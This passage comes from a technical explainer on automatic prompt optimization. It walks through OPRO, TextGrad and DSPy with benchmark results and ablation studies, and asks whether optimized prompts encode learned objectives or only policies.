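- the 20 best instructions so far, each with its accuracy rounded to a whole number, in ascending order so that the best comes last;
- three training questions with their answers, and a marker that shows where the instruction will go;
- a request for a new text that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

At each step, the loop sends this meta-prompt to the optimizer model eight times, with enough randomness to get different replies, then scores the new instructions and updates the list. It runs for 200 steps by default. The optimizer model receives a single score for each instruction and no record of which questions the scorer got wrong.

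### From 60.5 to 80.2

The best-known run uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Yang and colleagues computed training accuracy on a fixed sample of 3.5% of the training problems, or about 260. The optimizer was a version of Google's PaLM 2-L trained to follow instructions. The scorer was PaLM 2-L without this training, which only continues text, so the loop placed each instruction at the start of the answer and the scorer continued from there.

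| Instruction | Step | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's solve the problem" | Start | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| "Let's break it down!" | 4 | 71.3% | – |
| "Let's calculate our way to the solution!" | 5 | 73.9% | – |
| "Let's do the math!" | 6 | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 107 | 80.2% | 80.2% |

The scorer solved 34.0% of the test problems with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step.", a well-known phrase written by people.

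Most of the gain came within six steps. The next hundred steps added two points of training accuracy, or about five problems. The gap on the test set is larger, about 50 problems, but Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest *test* accuracy for each pair of models. Because the selection depended partly on test results, 80.2% is probably slightly too high.

The average quality of each batch rises later than the quality of the best instruction. After one good instruction appears, the optimizer model writes variations on it, and these gradually replace the weaker entries on the list. Once only strong entries remain, all eight new proposals tend to be good.

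To test whether the list matters, Yang and colleagues also asked the optimizer model for 50 instructions in a single step, showing it only the starting instruction and its score. None of the 50 beat "Let's solve the problem". The loop had found the higher-scoring "Let's do the math!" after trying at most 48 instructions.

### Finding a line without seeing the formula

In a simpler demonstration from the same paper, Yang and colleagues chose a slope $w$ and an intercept $b$ and generated 50 points near the line $y = wx + b$. The optimizer model had to find the two numbers from a list of past pairs and their function values, which began with five pairs of random numbers between 10 and 20. Its meta-prompt asked for a pair $(w, b)$ with a lower function value than those on the list and never mentioned a line. Yang and colleagues hid the formula because a model that sees it can often calculate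 the solution directly.

Their sample meta-prompt lists (18, 15) with the value 10,386,334 and (17, 18) with the value 9,204,724. Both numbers fit the sum of squared errors for a line with $w = 2$ and $b = 30$, one of the settings they tested. If $\Delta w$ and $\Delta b$ are the distances from the true values, the hidden function is, apart from noise,

$$L = 42{,}925\,\Delta w^2 + 2{,}550\,\Delta w\,\Delta b + 50\,\Delta b^2$$

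A model can make progress without any of this information. If the value falls from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), then (8, 4) is worth trying, and GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to propose it. When the true pair was (15, 14), inside the starting square of 121 whole-number pairs, GPT-4 reached it after trying 17 different pairs on average. When the true pair was (36, −1), it needed 116 pairs and about 50 steps. Copying the best entries could not have produced (36, −1), which lies far outside the range of the starting pairs.

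The failures show how roughly the model represents the function. Suppose $w$ is 1 too low and $b$ is 25 too high, which gives a loss of 10,425. Correcting $w$ alone raises the loss to 31,250, and lowering $b$ by 1 raises it to 10,525. The loss falls only when both numbers change together. Yang and colleagues saw their models get stuck at points like this because the models often changed one number at a time. The models also output incorrect function values for pairs that nobody had evaluated.

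So the models seem to have picked up little more than which direction lowered the function's value. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found something similar in other searches with a hidden function, where the next proposal stayed close to the best point so far, whatever the prompt. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) instead showed models the formula. The models used its structure and often came close to the best solution, but they became less reliable as the number of variables grew.

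### A learned objective, or an estimate of someone else's?

In the GSM8K run, the optimizer model may likewise form an idea of what raises accuracy. Whether that idea counts as a learned objective depends on what the feedback supplied. In the children's game of hot and cold, a player learns where the hidden object is from calls of "warmer" and "colder", but wants to find it because of the rules. In OPRO, the meta-prompt has the same role as the rules. It contains a request for a high score at every step, including the first, when there is hardly any feedback to learn from. The optimizer model then learns from the list what is likely to score well.

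The optimizer model's picture is therefore better described as an estimate of an outside objective. The model forms this estimate anew from the list on every call and couldn't form it without the list. If the experimenters changed the scoring rule halfway through a run, the estimate would presumably change too, but with a delay, because old entries would keep their old scores until new entries replaced them.

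Whether the optimizer model estimates anything at all when it writes instructions is less certain than in the regression task. Two ablations bear on this:

- **Order.** Listing the instructions from worst to best gave better final accuracy and faster progress than listing them from best to worst or at random.
- **Scores.** Hiding the numbers while keeping the ascending order made the proposals worse.

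The second result suggests that the optimizer model uses the numbers. But even with the numbers hidden, OPRO still used the scores to choose and order the 20 instructions it showed the model. An optimizer model that only imitated the last few entries would still improve, because the loop keeps putting better entries there. Yang and colleagues suspect that the order matters because models tend to produce text similar to the end of their prompt.

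Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, though with past attempts at a task rather than instructions. They gave each model its own earlier attempts with scores, then reversed the scores, randomized them or removed them. The models still improved almost as much as they did with the true scores. In a stricter version that used the same attempts in every condition, the improvement depended on correct scores in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. An attempt's position in the list had a much larger effect than its score. Moving the best attempt to the end raised the rate at which the model reproduced it from 3.0% to 13.2%, while changing its score shifted that rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

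Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their method also lists all past attempts with their scores. On a puzzle that requires making 24 from four numbers, it brought GPT-4.1 to 90% within 50 attempts, compared with 49% for picking the best of many independent attempts. Removing the scores lowered performance. The difference may come from the models, since Kwon and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on a model with nine billion parameters and tested none that they knew to have more than 100 billion. Song and colleagues still place OPRO closer to imitating selected examples than to reinforcement learning, because it discards its failures.

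The history may also matter less than the one-step comparison suggests. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to improve prompts for a small Llama model on four reasoning tasks. When the optimizer model saw only the latest prompt and its score, average accuracy reached 41.1%. Adding the highest-scoring earlier prompts raised it to 41.8%, and adding the earlier prompts closest in meaning raised it to 42.5%.

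The regression task gives better evidence than the instruction task that the model works out what an outside score rewards. With instructions, much of the gain could come from the loop keeping high-scoring instructions and the optimizer model imitating them.

### What the finished instruction contains

When the run ends, the developer keeps one instruction from the list and discards the rest. One such instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," contains no scores and doesn't mention accuracy or mathematics. The scorer model receives only this instruction and the question, without anything the optimizer model may have inferred about the score.

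The scorer gets no feedback while it answers the test problems, so its 80.2% accuracy already shows that the stored instruction works without the score. The instruction also did better than "Let's think step by step." on two other mathematics datasets, with 95.3% against 85.7% on MultiArith and 54.3% against 44.9% on AQuA. The loop stored a policy, in the form of a good way to begin an answer.

Some other winning texts have even less to do with a goal. In a run where plain PaLM 2-L was both optimizer and scorer, "Let's do it:" raised GSM8K training accuracy from about 33% to 75.1%. Yang and colleagues also ran OPRO on Big-Bench Hard, a suite of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. For questions about a table of penguins, the winning text was "Here is my new text:", which looks like a stray piece of the optimizer model's reply. It scored 71.8% on the test questions, against 69.2% for no instruction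 at all.

A few instructions do name a criterion. On a task about humorous alterations of names, the best instruction was "Which is the funniest pun on the artist or movie name?", which raised test accuracy from 76.5% to 88.0%. The scorer could use that sentence to compare options, so it comes closer than the others to passing the ranking test. But the criterion restates what the questions already ask for, and the scorer would apply it only to the options each question provides.

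Some instructions overfit the training questions, and training accuracy on Big-Bench Hard was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. Yang and colleagues argue that this does little harm if all candidates overfit to a similar degree, because the instruction that scores best on the training questions will then still score best on other questions. When they set aside validation questions in two settings, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy.

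The argument can fail, as it does on a task that asks who ends up holding which object after a series of swaps. The winning instruction, which begins "Claire has the blue ball", raised training accuracy from 14% to 32%, or nine more correct answers out of 50. On the 200 test questions, the scorer got 16.5% with this instruction and 23.5% with none, and would have got 61.5% with "Let's think step by step."

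### Three sentences that mean nearly the same thing

Yang and colleagues report the following test accuracies on GSM8K, all with PaLM 2-L as the scorer:

| Instruction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem together." | 60.5% |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4% |

The third sentence combines the other two, and a person would take all three as an invitation to solve the problem. Yet the scorer gets about 295 fewer problems right with the third than with the first. The wording itself seems to affect the results by making some continuations more likely than others. If the scorer's output depended on an instruction's purpose instead, sentences with the same purpose should lead to similar results. The effect of wording is less surprising because this scorer was not trained to follow instructions, and each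 sentence appeared as the opening words of its answer.

Stating the goal outright didn't help either. A longer variant of "Let's think step by step." that adds "to be sure we have the right answer" scored only 58.8%. With text-bison as the scorer, the order reversed, and the longer variant scored 65.6% against 64.4% for the shorter one. The instruction that scores highest in an OPRO run is therefore fitted to a particular model as well as to a task, and its literal meaning is a poor guide to why it scored highest.

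This sensitivity may be partly a measurement artefact. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the reported effect of wording came from rigid scoring methods, which reject correct answers in an unexpected form. Some of the missing 295 problems could have been answered correctly but marked wrong for this reason. The paper also found newer models more robust than earlier work had suggested, so the case that a model doesn't read an instruction for its purpose is much stronger for PaLM 2-L than for a current model.

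### Smaller models, and newer ones

OPRO needs a capable optimizer model. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the GSM8K experiment with smaller models, using the same model as optimizer and scorer:

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO | Instruction found by OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3% | 29.8% | "The correlation is present" |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 32.1% | "Using the provided information, we can find the solution" |
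| Llama 2 13B | 32.8% | 31.2% | "Let's think about" |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4% | 28.0% | "The correlation is present" |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 76.9% | A long request for "the utmost precision" |

After a hundred steps of optimization, the instructions for three of the four smaller models scored lower than a simple phrase that anyone could have written. The exception was "The correlation is present", which doesn't mention mathematics or state an aim. Llama 2 13B also failed at the regression task. Its output described an unsuccessful attempt at gradient descent and included a request for help.

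The Gemini-Pro instruction contains a promise of precision in solving "diverse grade school mathematical problems". In one of their meta-prompts, Yang and colleagues ask for text that will "enhance the precision in solving diverse grade school math problems". The optimizer model may have copied this request into its instruction. If so, the loop's goal can enter the stored text through copying, although the scorer might still treat it only as a cue for a careful style.

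With newer models, the gradual improvement over many steps seen in 2023 has largely disappeared. Melcer and colleagues found in December 2025 that training accuracy with Claude 3.7 Sonnet levelled off early. They tested a method based on written criticism rather than OPRO itself, and they attribute the contrast with OPRO to modern models writing a fairly complex prompt at the first step. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that tune the settings of machine-learning programs, with most of the total improvement coming in the first round. Some models also have little left to gain. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which used other optimizers, four of eight models showed no significant improvement, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

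At the first step, the list of past scores is almost empty. If a prompt is already good at that point, most of its content comes from the optimizer model's prior knowledge and any examples it has seen, as with the texts in the first section that hardly depended on the score.

A strong optimizer model may also learn about the objective from sources other than the list. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) tested a newer prompt optimizer on a task where a good reply must be useful without leaking private information. GPT-5 reached 93.1% when the evaluator reported quality and leakage separately, but only 85.3% when it reported a single combined score. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.3% with the combined score alone. The paper attributes this to Opus's ability to read the individual replies and infer where the balance between quality and leakage was wrong. OPRO's meta-prompt contains no such replies. Yang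 and colleagues tried adding questions that the scorer had got wrong, found little difference, and suggested richer feedback about errors as the next step.

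## TextGrad: written criticism passed back from a loss

OPRO shows its optimizer model how well each instruction scored, but not why. In TextGrad, a language model reads an output and its evaluation and writes down what is wrong, and the system passes this criticism back to the text that produced the output. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) calls the criticism a textual gradient, after the numerical gradients used to train neural networks. Criticism in words can describe a goal, which a score alone can't, so a TextGrad prompt is more likely than an OPRO instruction to end up containing one.

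### The earlier method

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced textual gradients in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, a year before TextGrad. Their method improves prompts for classification tasks, such as deciding whether an online comment is hate speech. In each round, a model applies the current prompt to 64 training examples, and a program collects the mistakes. Following three fixed instructions, a model suggests what in the prompt could have led to the mistakes, edits the prompt to remove the flaw, and writes rewordings of the result. The method then estimates each candidate's score on training data and keeps the best four for the next round.

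In mathematics, the gradient of a loss points toward higher loss, and gradient descent steps the other way. Pryzant and colleagues keep this convention by using criticism that describes what makes the prompt bad, then editing the prompt in the opposite direction. In TextGrad, the criticism describes how to improve the text, so the edit follows it.

On four tasks, the method beat the starting prompt by 15.3% on average. A search that generated variants without criticism and kept the ones that scored well came within 3.9% of it. Most of the gain therefore came from selection by score, and the rest from the criticism.

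### The graph and the backward pass

When engineers train a neural network, they need to know how the loss would change if they changed any one of its numbers slightly. A number $v$ deep inside the network affects the loss $L$ only through the numbers that the network computes from it, its *successors*. The chain rule of calculus adds up the effects:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_{w \in \mathrm{Succ}(v)} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial v}$$

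Here $\partial L/\partial w$ measures how the loss changes with a successor $w$, and $\partial w/\partial v$ measures how $w$ changes with $v$. Backpropagation applies this rule backwards from the loss, so the gradients of each number's successors are computed before its own.

TextGrad keeps the order of work and replaces the numbers with text. It represents a system as a computation graph in which each node is a text, such as a prompt, a question, an answer or an evaluation. An arrow runs from $v$ to $w$ if the system used $v$ to produce $w$. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then write

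$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w \in \mathrm{Succ}(v)} \nabla_f\!\left(v,\, w,\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)$$

The fraction on the left is only a name for a collection of criticisms of $v$. The symbol $\nabla_f$ stands for a request to a language model. The model receives the text $v$, the text $w$ that came from it and the criticism of $w$, and explains how to improve $v$. The union sign $\bigcup$ means that the system collects one reply for each successor of $v$. If one prompt is used for three questions, its successors are the three answers, so it receives three criticisms.

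The update is a further request. The optimizer model reads $v$ with its criticisms and writes a replacement:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{TGD.step}\!\left(v,\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\right)$$

TGD stands for textual gradient descent. The developer decides which texts the loop may change, usually the prompt but not the question.

Despite the similar notation, a union of criticisms behaves differently from a sum of gradients. If two paths through a network give gradients of +2 and −2, they cancel and the number doesn't change. If one criticism asks for shorter answers and another for longer ones, both remain, and the optimizer model has to decide between them. The union also grows with each criticism, while a sum of a thousand numerical gradients takes up no more space than a single one. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, found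 that extra training examples brought diminishing returns because the criticisms approach the limit of what a model can read, and models make poorer use of long inputs well before that limit. To address this, they keep the input short and draw on earlier prompts, favouring those with high validation accuracy.

### One prompt through a full pass

Yuksekgonul and colleagues give an example from Object Counting, a task in which a model counts the items in a list. The starting prompt tells the model to think step by step and put the number on the last line.

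1. **Forward.** The question asks for the number of vegetables in a list of seven kinds, with three yams and one of everything else. The model notes that there are three yams but counts them as one item and answers 7. The correct answer is 9.
2. **Loss.** A program compares the last number in the answer with the answer key and finds that they differ.
3. **Backward to the answer.** A model criticizes the answer in light of this result. The printed example omits this criticism, but it presumably concerns the yams.
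4. **Backward to the prompt.** A model reads the prompt, the question, the answer and the criticism of the answer. It replies that the prompt should require the quantity of each item and the sum, and should ask for a check of the intermediate steps.
5. **Update.** The optimizer model receives the prompt and this advice, and writes a new prompt.

In the experiment, each update used three questions, and the loop kept a new prompt only if it did better on 100 validation questions. After 12 updates, the prompt told the model to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and double-check the count. Accuracy on new questions rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

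The answer key contains what the developers want, a correct count. By the fourth step, the criticism has turned this aim into a procedure for counting, and that procedure enters the prompt. The finished prompt does mention "accuracy" as the purpose of double-checking, but the model that reads it has no answer key to measure accuracy against and can only carry out the procedure.

The translation can also introduce an aim that nobody had. In another printed example, the model correctly counts eight animals, but the criticism recommends a shorter reply, "Total animals: 8", to speed up the program that checks it. The score doesn't depend on how long the check takes. The critic was apparently given a description of the checking program and treated that program as the thing to improve. It gave this feedback even though TextGrad's standing instruction is to give none when an answer is already right.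 An optimizer model that followed the advice might have removed the step-by-step counting that the correct answers depend on.

Wang, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *How to Correctly Do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems*, raise a different objection to the backward step. In the formula, $\nabla_f$ takes the text $v$ and its successor $w$ as inputs, but not the other texts that helped to produce $w$. A critic that followed the formula literally would advise on a prompt without seeing the question, and might recommend writing the last correct answer into the prompt. In calculus, $\partial w/\partial v$ generally depends on the current values of all the inputs to $w$. The objection is right about the formula, but it applies less to the counting example, where the critic sees the question, and matters more in systems where several components feed into one another.

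### Losses that are programs and losses that are instructions

TextGrad accepts almost anything as a loss, and the 2024 experiments use quite different ones:

| Task | What evaluates the text |
|---|---|
| Object Counting, GSM8K | A program compares the final number with the answer key |
| Word Sorting | A model compares the sorted list with the answer key |
| LeetCode Hard | A model reads the program and the results of a few tests, and looks for weaknesses |
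| Graduate-level science questions | A model looks for reasons why the answer could be wrong, without an answer key |
| Drug molecules | Programs compute two numbers, and a model criticizes the molecule in light of both |

In all but the first row, the loss includes an instruction that a person wrote and a model reads. The LeetCode instruction, for example, includes a warning that harder tests will follow, so passing the visible ones isn't enough. These instructions define what counts as good, and the loop never rewrites them. They are objectives written as text, but they belong to the fixed score $S$, not the text parameter $p$.

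The molecule experiment has the clearest evidence that such a text works as an objective. One program estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a target protein, and another estimates how much it resembles a usable drug. The two aims conflict because large molecules tend to bind better and small ones tend to make better drugs. The critic's instruction includes both scores and states that binding is ten times as important. Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed this ratio, which amounts to a changed-score test, and the balance between the two properties in the resulting molecules changed accordingly.

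The same wording also led to different molecules for different proteins. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the loop on 58 proteins, changing only the protein's name in the instruction and the target in the binding simulation, and the molecules improved on both measures in every case. The loop could pursue the same objective in different ways because at each step a program evaluated the latest molecule and a model compared the results with the instruction. A sentence in a finished prompt doesn't come with these steps unless the model reading it carries them out. People had also written the objective in advance, so the loop did not learn it from feedback.

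Each node in the graph also carries a description of its role, which developers can use to steer the result. If a developer describes an answer as "the final numerical answer", the optimizer model cuts it down to a number, but if the description mentions reasoning, the model keeps the reasoning. Developers can also add constraints, such as a required format for the last line. Besides the loss, the optimizer model therefore reads several human-written statements of what is wanted, and some of the final prompt may come from them.

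A fixed instruction can still be a poor measure of an answer's quality. For science questions, the model is instructed to act as a critical scientist and consider whether other answers could be true. It replies with criticism, not a number, so nothing in the loop establishes that a revised answer is better than the one it replaces. Huang and colleagues found that models reviewing their answers without an answer key often replace right answers with wrong ones. TextGrad reduces this risk by revising the answer three times and taking a majority vote among all the versions.

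### Improving one answer or a reusable prompt

In what Yuksekgonul and colleagues call instance optimization, TextGrad revises a text that is the solution to a single problem. The text might be a program, a molecule or the settings for a radiotherapy plan. When the loop stops, the user takes the result, and no model reads it as guidance for later tasks. The text is a product, so it isn't useful to ask whether it is a policy or an objective. Reflexion also works on one problem at a time, but it stores advice about the next attempt, whereas TextGrad rewrites the attempt.

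Prompt optimization produces a text that a model will read with every future question of a certain kind. The text has to generalize from a few examples. Here too, the question is whether it becomes an objective or only a policy.

*Nature* published a version of the TextGrad paper in 2025, under the title *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*. The preprint of 2024 had reported these results:

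| Task | Text under revision | Before | TextGrad | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Prompt | 77.8% | 91.9% | DSPy, 84.9% |
| Word Sorting | Prompt | 76.7% | 79.8% | DSPy, 79.8% |
| GSM8K | Prompt | 72.9% | 81.1% | DSPy, 81.1% |
| LeetCode Hard | Program | 23% | 36% | Reflexion, 31% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | Answer | 51.0% | 55.0% | Best earlier report, 53.6% |

For the three prompts, GPT-4o wrote the criticism and the weaker GPT-3.5 answered the questions. DSPy, the comparison system, added worked examples to the prompt without changing the instruction. GPT-4o did both jobs on the last two tasks. On LeetCode, TextGrad beat Reflexion by about two problems out of 39, averaged over five runs. On GPQA Diamond, it gained about eight questions out of 198, and some of that gain may come from the majority vote, which the baseline didn't have.

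These scores are now dated, but the method has held up reasonably well. In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran TextGrad with the same two models, and scores rose from 77.9% to 87.1% on Object Counting and from 76.3% to 82.5% on GSM8K. A stronger critic didn't necessarily help. With GPT-5 as the critic, Object Counting reached only 80.6%. Across ten tasks and three critics, TextGrad made the prompt worse in five of the 30 combinations.

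In another comparison, GPT-5.4 criticized prompts for GPT-5.4 mini. TextGrad raised accuracy from 18% to 44% on a harder version of Object Counting, but only from 98.0% to 98.2% on a revised version of GSM8K, where there were hardly any errors to criticize.

### What happens when the answer key is wrong

A numerical gradient depends entirely on the loss. Training a network on scrambled answers makes it worse at the real task, and with enough repetition it may memorize those answers. Melcer and colleagues, whose runs with wrong answers appeared in the first section, asked whether textual gradients behave the same way. Their December 2025 experiments replace TextGrad's own code with a simple loop of three requests: criticism of the answers, criticism of the prompt, and a new prompt.

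They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every role and three sets of questions: GPQA Diamond, the liar puzzles of Web of Lies, and Multistep Arithmetic with its invented operators. Each run made ten updates, using three of its 30 training questions for each. In the *naive* runs, the loop adopted every new prompt without testing it. In the *validated* runs, it generated three candidates per update and adopted the best one only if it scored higher than the current prompt on 50 other questions. There were 30 naive and five validated runs for each setting.

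The feedback contained correct answers, wrong answers or no answers. To make the wrong answers, Melcer and colleagues moved each multiple-choice answer to the next option, drew random solutions for the liar puzzles, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to each arithmetic result. A given question always had the same wrong answer. Melcer and colleagues then scored the finished prompts against the correct answers.

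Wrong answers caused no significant loss. The main experiment compared correct with wrong answers in 12 ways, and the p-values ranged from 0.20 to 0.94. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if correctness made no difference.) If there were no real effect, the lowest of 12 independent p-values would average about 0.08. Leaving the answers out did hurt, but only in the naive runs on the liar puzzles.

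In the runs of 100 updates, the loop went through the 30 training questions ten times. It did not memorize the correct answers or learn the wrong ones. Accuracy on the training questions stayed near its level after the first pass, so there was no sign of overfitting.

Most of this evidence comes from the naive runs, because the validated runs had only a 0.12 probability of detecting even a large effect (0.8 standard deviations). The results also come from one model, and Melcer and colleagues warn that they varied a lot from run to run.

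The wrong answers were also a limited test. In two of the three sets they were random, so a prompt could have matched them only by listing the answers to particular questions, which would conflict with the optimizer model's task of writing general instructions. In the third set, GPQA, a simple rule, "work out the right answer and choose the next option", would have matched the wrong key whenever the model could identify the real answer. The loop showed no sign of finding this rule, but each update showed the optimizer model only three questions, and it could have detected the pattern only by identifying the real answers with confidence. The experiment provides less evidence about scores that follow an obvious rule. For example, a loop that rewarded answers in French would very probably produce a prompt with an instruction to answer in French.

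### Neither an objective nor a close fit

These results cast doubt on both ways a stored text might reflect its score, as a learned objective or as a policy tuned to the loss. A learned objective has to come from the feedback. If feedback that names the wrong answers produces nearly the same prompt, then the prompt's criterion didn't come from the feedback, however much the prompt emphasizes correctness. A policy closely tuned to a loss should change when the loss changes. A prompt that doesn't change may still be an excellent policy, but its quality didn't come from the loss.

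The content of the remaining text comes mostly from the optimizer model. It is like a tutor's advice to read the question twice and check the working, which will improve pupils' marks under many different answer keys, and nobody could reconstruct the key from that advice.

Melcer and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, format and general working habits, and one of their control experiments supports it. They asked the model to improve the starting prompt without showing it any questions or answers, and accuracy still rose significantly on GPQA and on the arithmetic. Asking it only to reword the prompt did not improve accuracy. The finished GSM8K prompt from 2024 also fits this explanation, since it contains instructions to restate the problem, break it into steps and check each one.

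The chain of three requests that gives textual gradients their name also seems to matter little. Melcer and colleagues replaced it with a single request that showed the model everything and asked for a better prompt. The only significant difference they found was on the liar puzzles in the naive runs, where the full chain did better.

### Evidence that the feedback matters

General habits can't be the whole explanation. In the same experiments, prompts from runs with questions and correct answers beat prompts the model had improved without any data, both on the liar puzzles (in the naive runs) and on the arithmetic. Something in the examples helped, even if it wasn't the exact answers.

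The liar puzzles suggest why wrong answers in the feedback were harmless and missing ones were not, though Melcer and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The model often answers "unknown" when it could have worked out who is lying. Even a wrong answer key would contradict most of these replies, so the criticism could still be right that the model gives up too soon. Feedback without answers gives no such signal. In one of the most successful prompts, from a run with a trained critic, the passage that mattered most told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely and claimed that every puzzle has a definite solution. The claim is false, but it raises accuracy because "unknown" is rarely the right answer in this particular set of questions. A prompt that exploits this is fitted to the score in a way that advice to think carefully is not.

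Xu and colleagues found that it matters a great deal whether the criticism comes from failures or from successes. They compared several versions of the loop, with GPT-4o as the critic and GPT-3.5 answering:

| Source of criticism | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct answers only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| Correct and incorrect answers | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
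| Incorrect answers only, no check for regressions | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Incorrect answers only, with the check | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The check rejects a new prompt if it does too much worse on questions the original prompt could already answer. The third row has exactly the same figures as plain TextGrad elsewhere in the paper, so the version in that row may not have used the check. The fairest comparison is then between the third and fourth rows, where restricting criticism to failures adds one to five points.

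This method depends on the labels because it needs an answer key to tell failures from successes. The two studies are still hard to compare. A wrong key makes almost every attempt look like a failure, including the correct ones. If criticism of correct answers is as useless as Xu and colleagues found, the runs with a wrong key should have done worse, but they didn't. Perhaps Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognized that the key was wrong, or perhaps being told of a failure is enough to prompt useful advice about care and persistence. Xu and colleagues didn't test wrong labels, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

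They also saw a form of overfitting. In one run that used only failures and no check, accuracy rose to 88.9% and then fell to 73.2% after 12 steps, by which time the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens. The prompt had followed its feedback too closely, and the rules added for each hard case got in the way on easy ones. Melcer and colleagues saw no such overfitting in 100 steps. The answering model may explain the difference, since a long list of rules probably confuses GPT-3.5 more easily than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

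The choice of task also matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can often check a step in a proof or a sum without the answer key, so it loses little when the key is wrong. Pryzant and colleagues worked on tasks where annotators had to choose a cutoff, for instance between a rude comment and hate speech, and a model can't deduce which cutoff a particular group chose. Their method turned vague task descriptions into more precise instructions for annotators, and it could not have found the right instructions from scrambled labels. Nobody has repeated the wrong-answer experiment on a task like this, where a close dependence on the labels seems most likely.

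The score may have its strongest effect when the loop decides which prompts to keep. Wang and colleagues removed one part of their own method at a time and measured accuracy on LIAR, a set of political statements to classify as true or false. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard errors:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.2% ± 3.2 |
| Without written criticism | 66.0% ± 2.8 |
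| With criticism that ignores neighbouring inputs | 63.2% ± 4.1 |
| Without the validation check | 49.2% ± 5.0 |

Removing the criticism lowered accuracy by five points, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the check lowered it by 22 points, to below half on a yes-or-no task. Melcer and colleagues found a weaker hint that the check matters. When the feedback was already wrong, making the validation answers wrong too lowered accuracy on the arithmetic task (p = 0.024, just inside their threshold), but this comparison was exploratory, with five runs on each side. They found no general benefit from validation. In a follow-up on the liar puzzles, choosing among five candidates beat the naive loop, but checking a single candidate against the current prompt did not. The benefit there seems to have come from having more prompts to choose from, and much less from rejecting bad ones.

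## DSPy, MIPROv2 and GEPA: prompts compiled against a metric

When Wang and colleagues tested the components of their system, the check that rejects low-scoring prompts mattered more than the written criticism. DSPy, a framework for writing programs that call language models, is built around a similar check. The developer writes the program and a separate function, called the metric, that scores its output. An optimizer then searches for prompts that make the program score well. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, call this step compiling, after the software that translates code into machine instructions.

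### What the developer writes and what the optimizer writes

A DSPy program consists of modules, each of which calls a model with its own prompt. The developer describes a module by its inputs and outputs, such as "question -> answer", and DSPy builds a basic prompt from the description. A program for HotPotQA might have one module that writes search queries and another that answers the question from the retrieved articles.

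The metric is ordinary code. The simplest version compares the answer with an answer key. Khattab and colleagues give a stricter one that also requires the answer to appear in one of the retrieved passages. A metric may also call language models, and a developer can write it as a second DSPy program.

Write $\mu$ for the metric, $\Phi$ for the program, and $p$ for all the instructions and worked examples in its prompts. The first section's search for the highest expected score then becomes a search for the highest average over a training set $D$:

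$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,m) \in D} \mu\big(\Phi_p(x),\, m\big)$$

Here $x$ is an input, and $m$ is any information the metric uses to score the output, such as the correct answer. The search can raise the average only by changing $p$.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) presents the search as an algorithm that takes the metric $\mu$ as an input. The algorithm repeats three steps: propose new texts, compute their average score on a batch of examples, and update the optimizer's record of what worked. None of these steps changes $\mu$, though a developer who finds a flaw in it can rewrite it and compile again.

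### Examples from runs that passed

The first DSPy optimizers mostly leave the instructions unchanged and add worked examples. They run the program on training questions, record each module's inputs and outputs, and use the records from runs that pass the metric as examples in the modules' prompts. The training data needs correct answers only for the program as a whole. If a HotPotQA run ends in the right answer, its search queries become examples of good queries, although nobody has judged them. The optimizer can then try several random sets of examples and keep the one that scores best.

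On GSM8K, Khattab and colleagues tested a single-module program in which GPT-3.5 had to answer without a separate field for reasoning. It solved 24.0% of the development questions. Adding examples from passing runs to the prompt raised this to 44.0%, and a second round, in which the improved program supplied the examples, raised it to 64.7%. The finished prompts let the model reason inside the answer field. This passed the metric, which checks only the final number. A metric that accepted only a bare number would have rejected those runs, and the examples would have been different.

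An example of this kind is about as pure a policy as a text can be, because it records an input and a response that passed but doesn't state what the response was meant to achieve.

### MIPROv2 and the search over combinations

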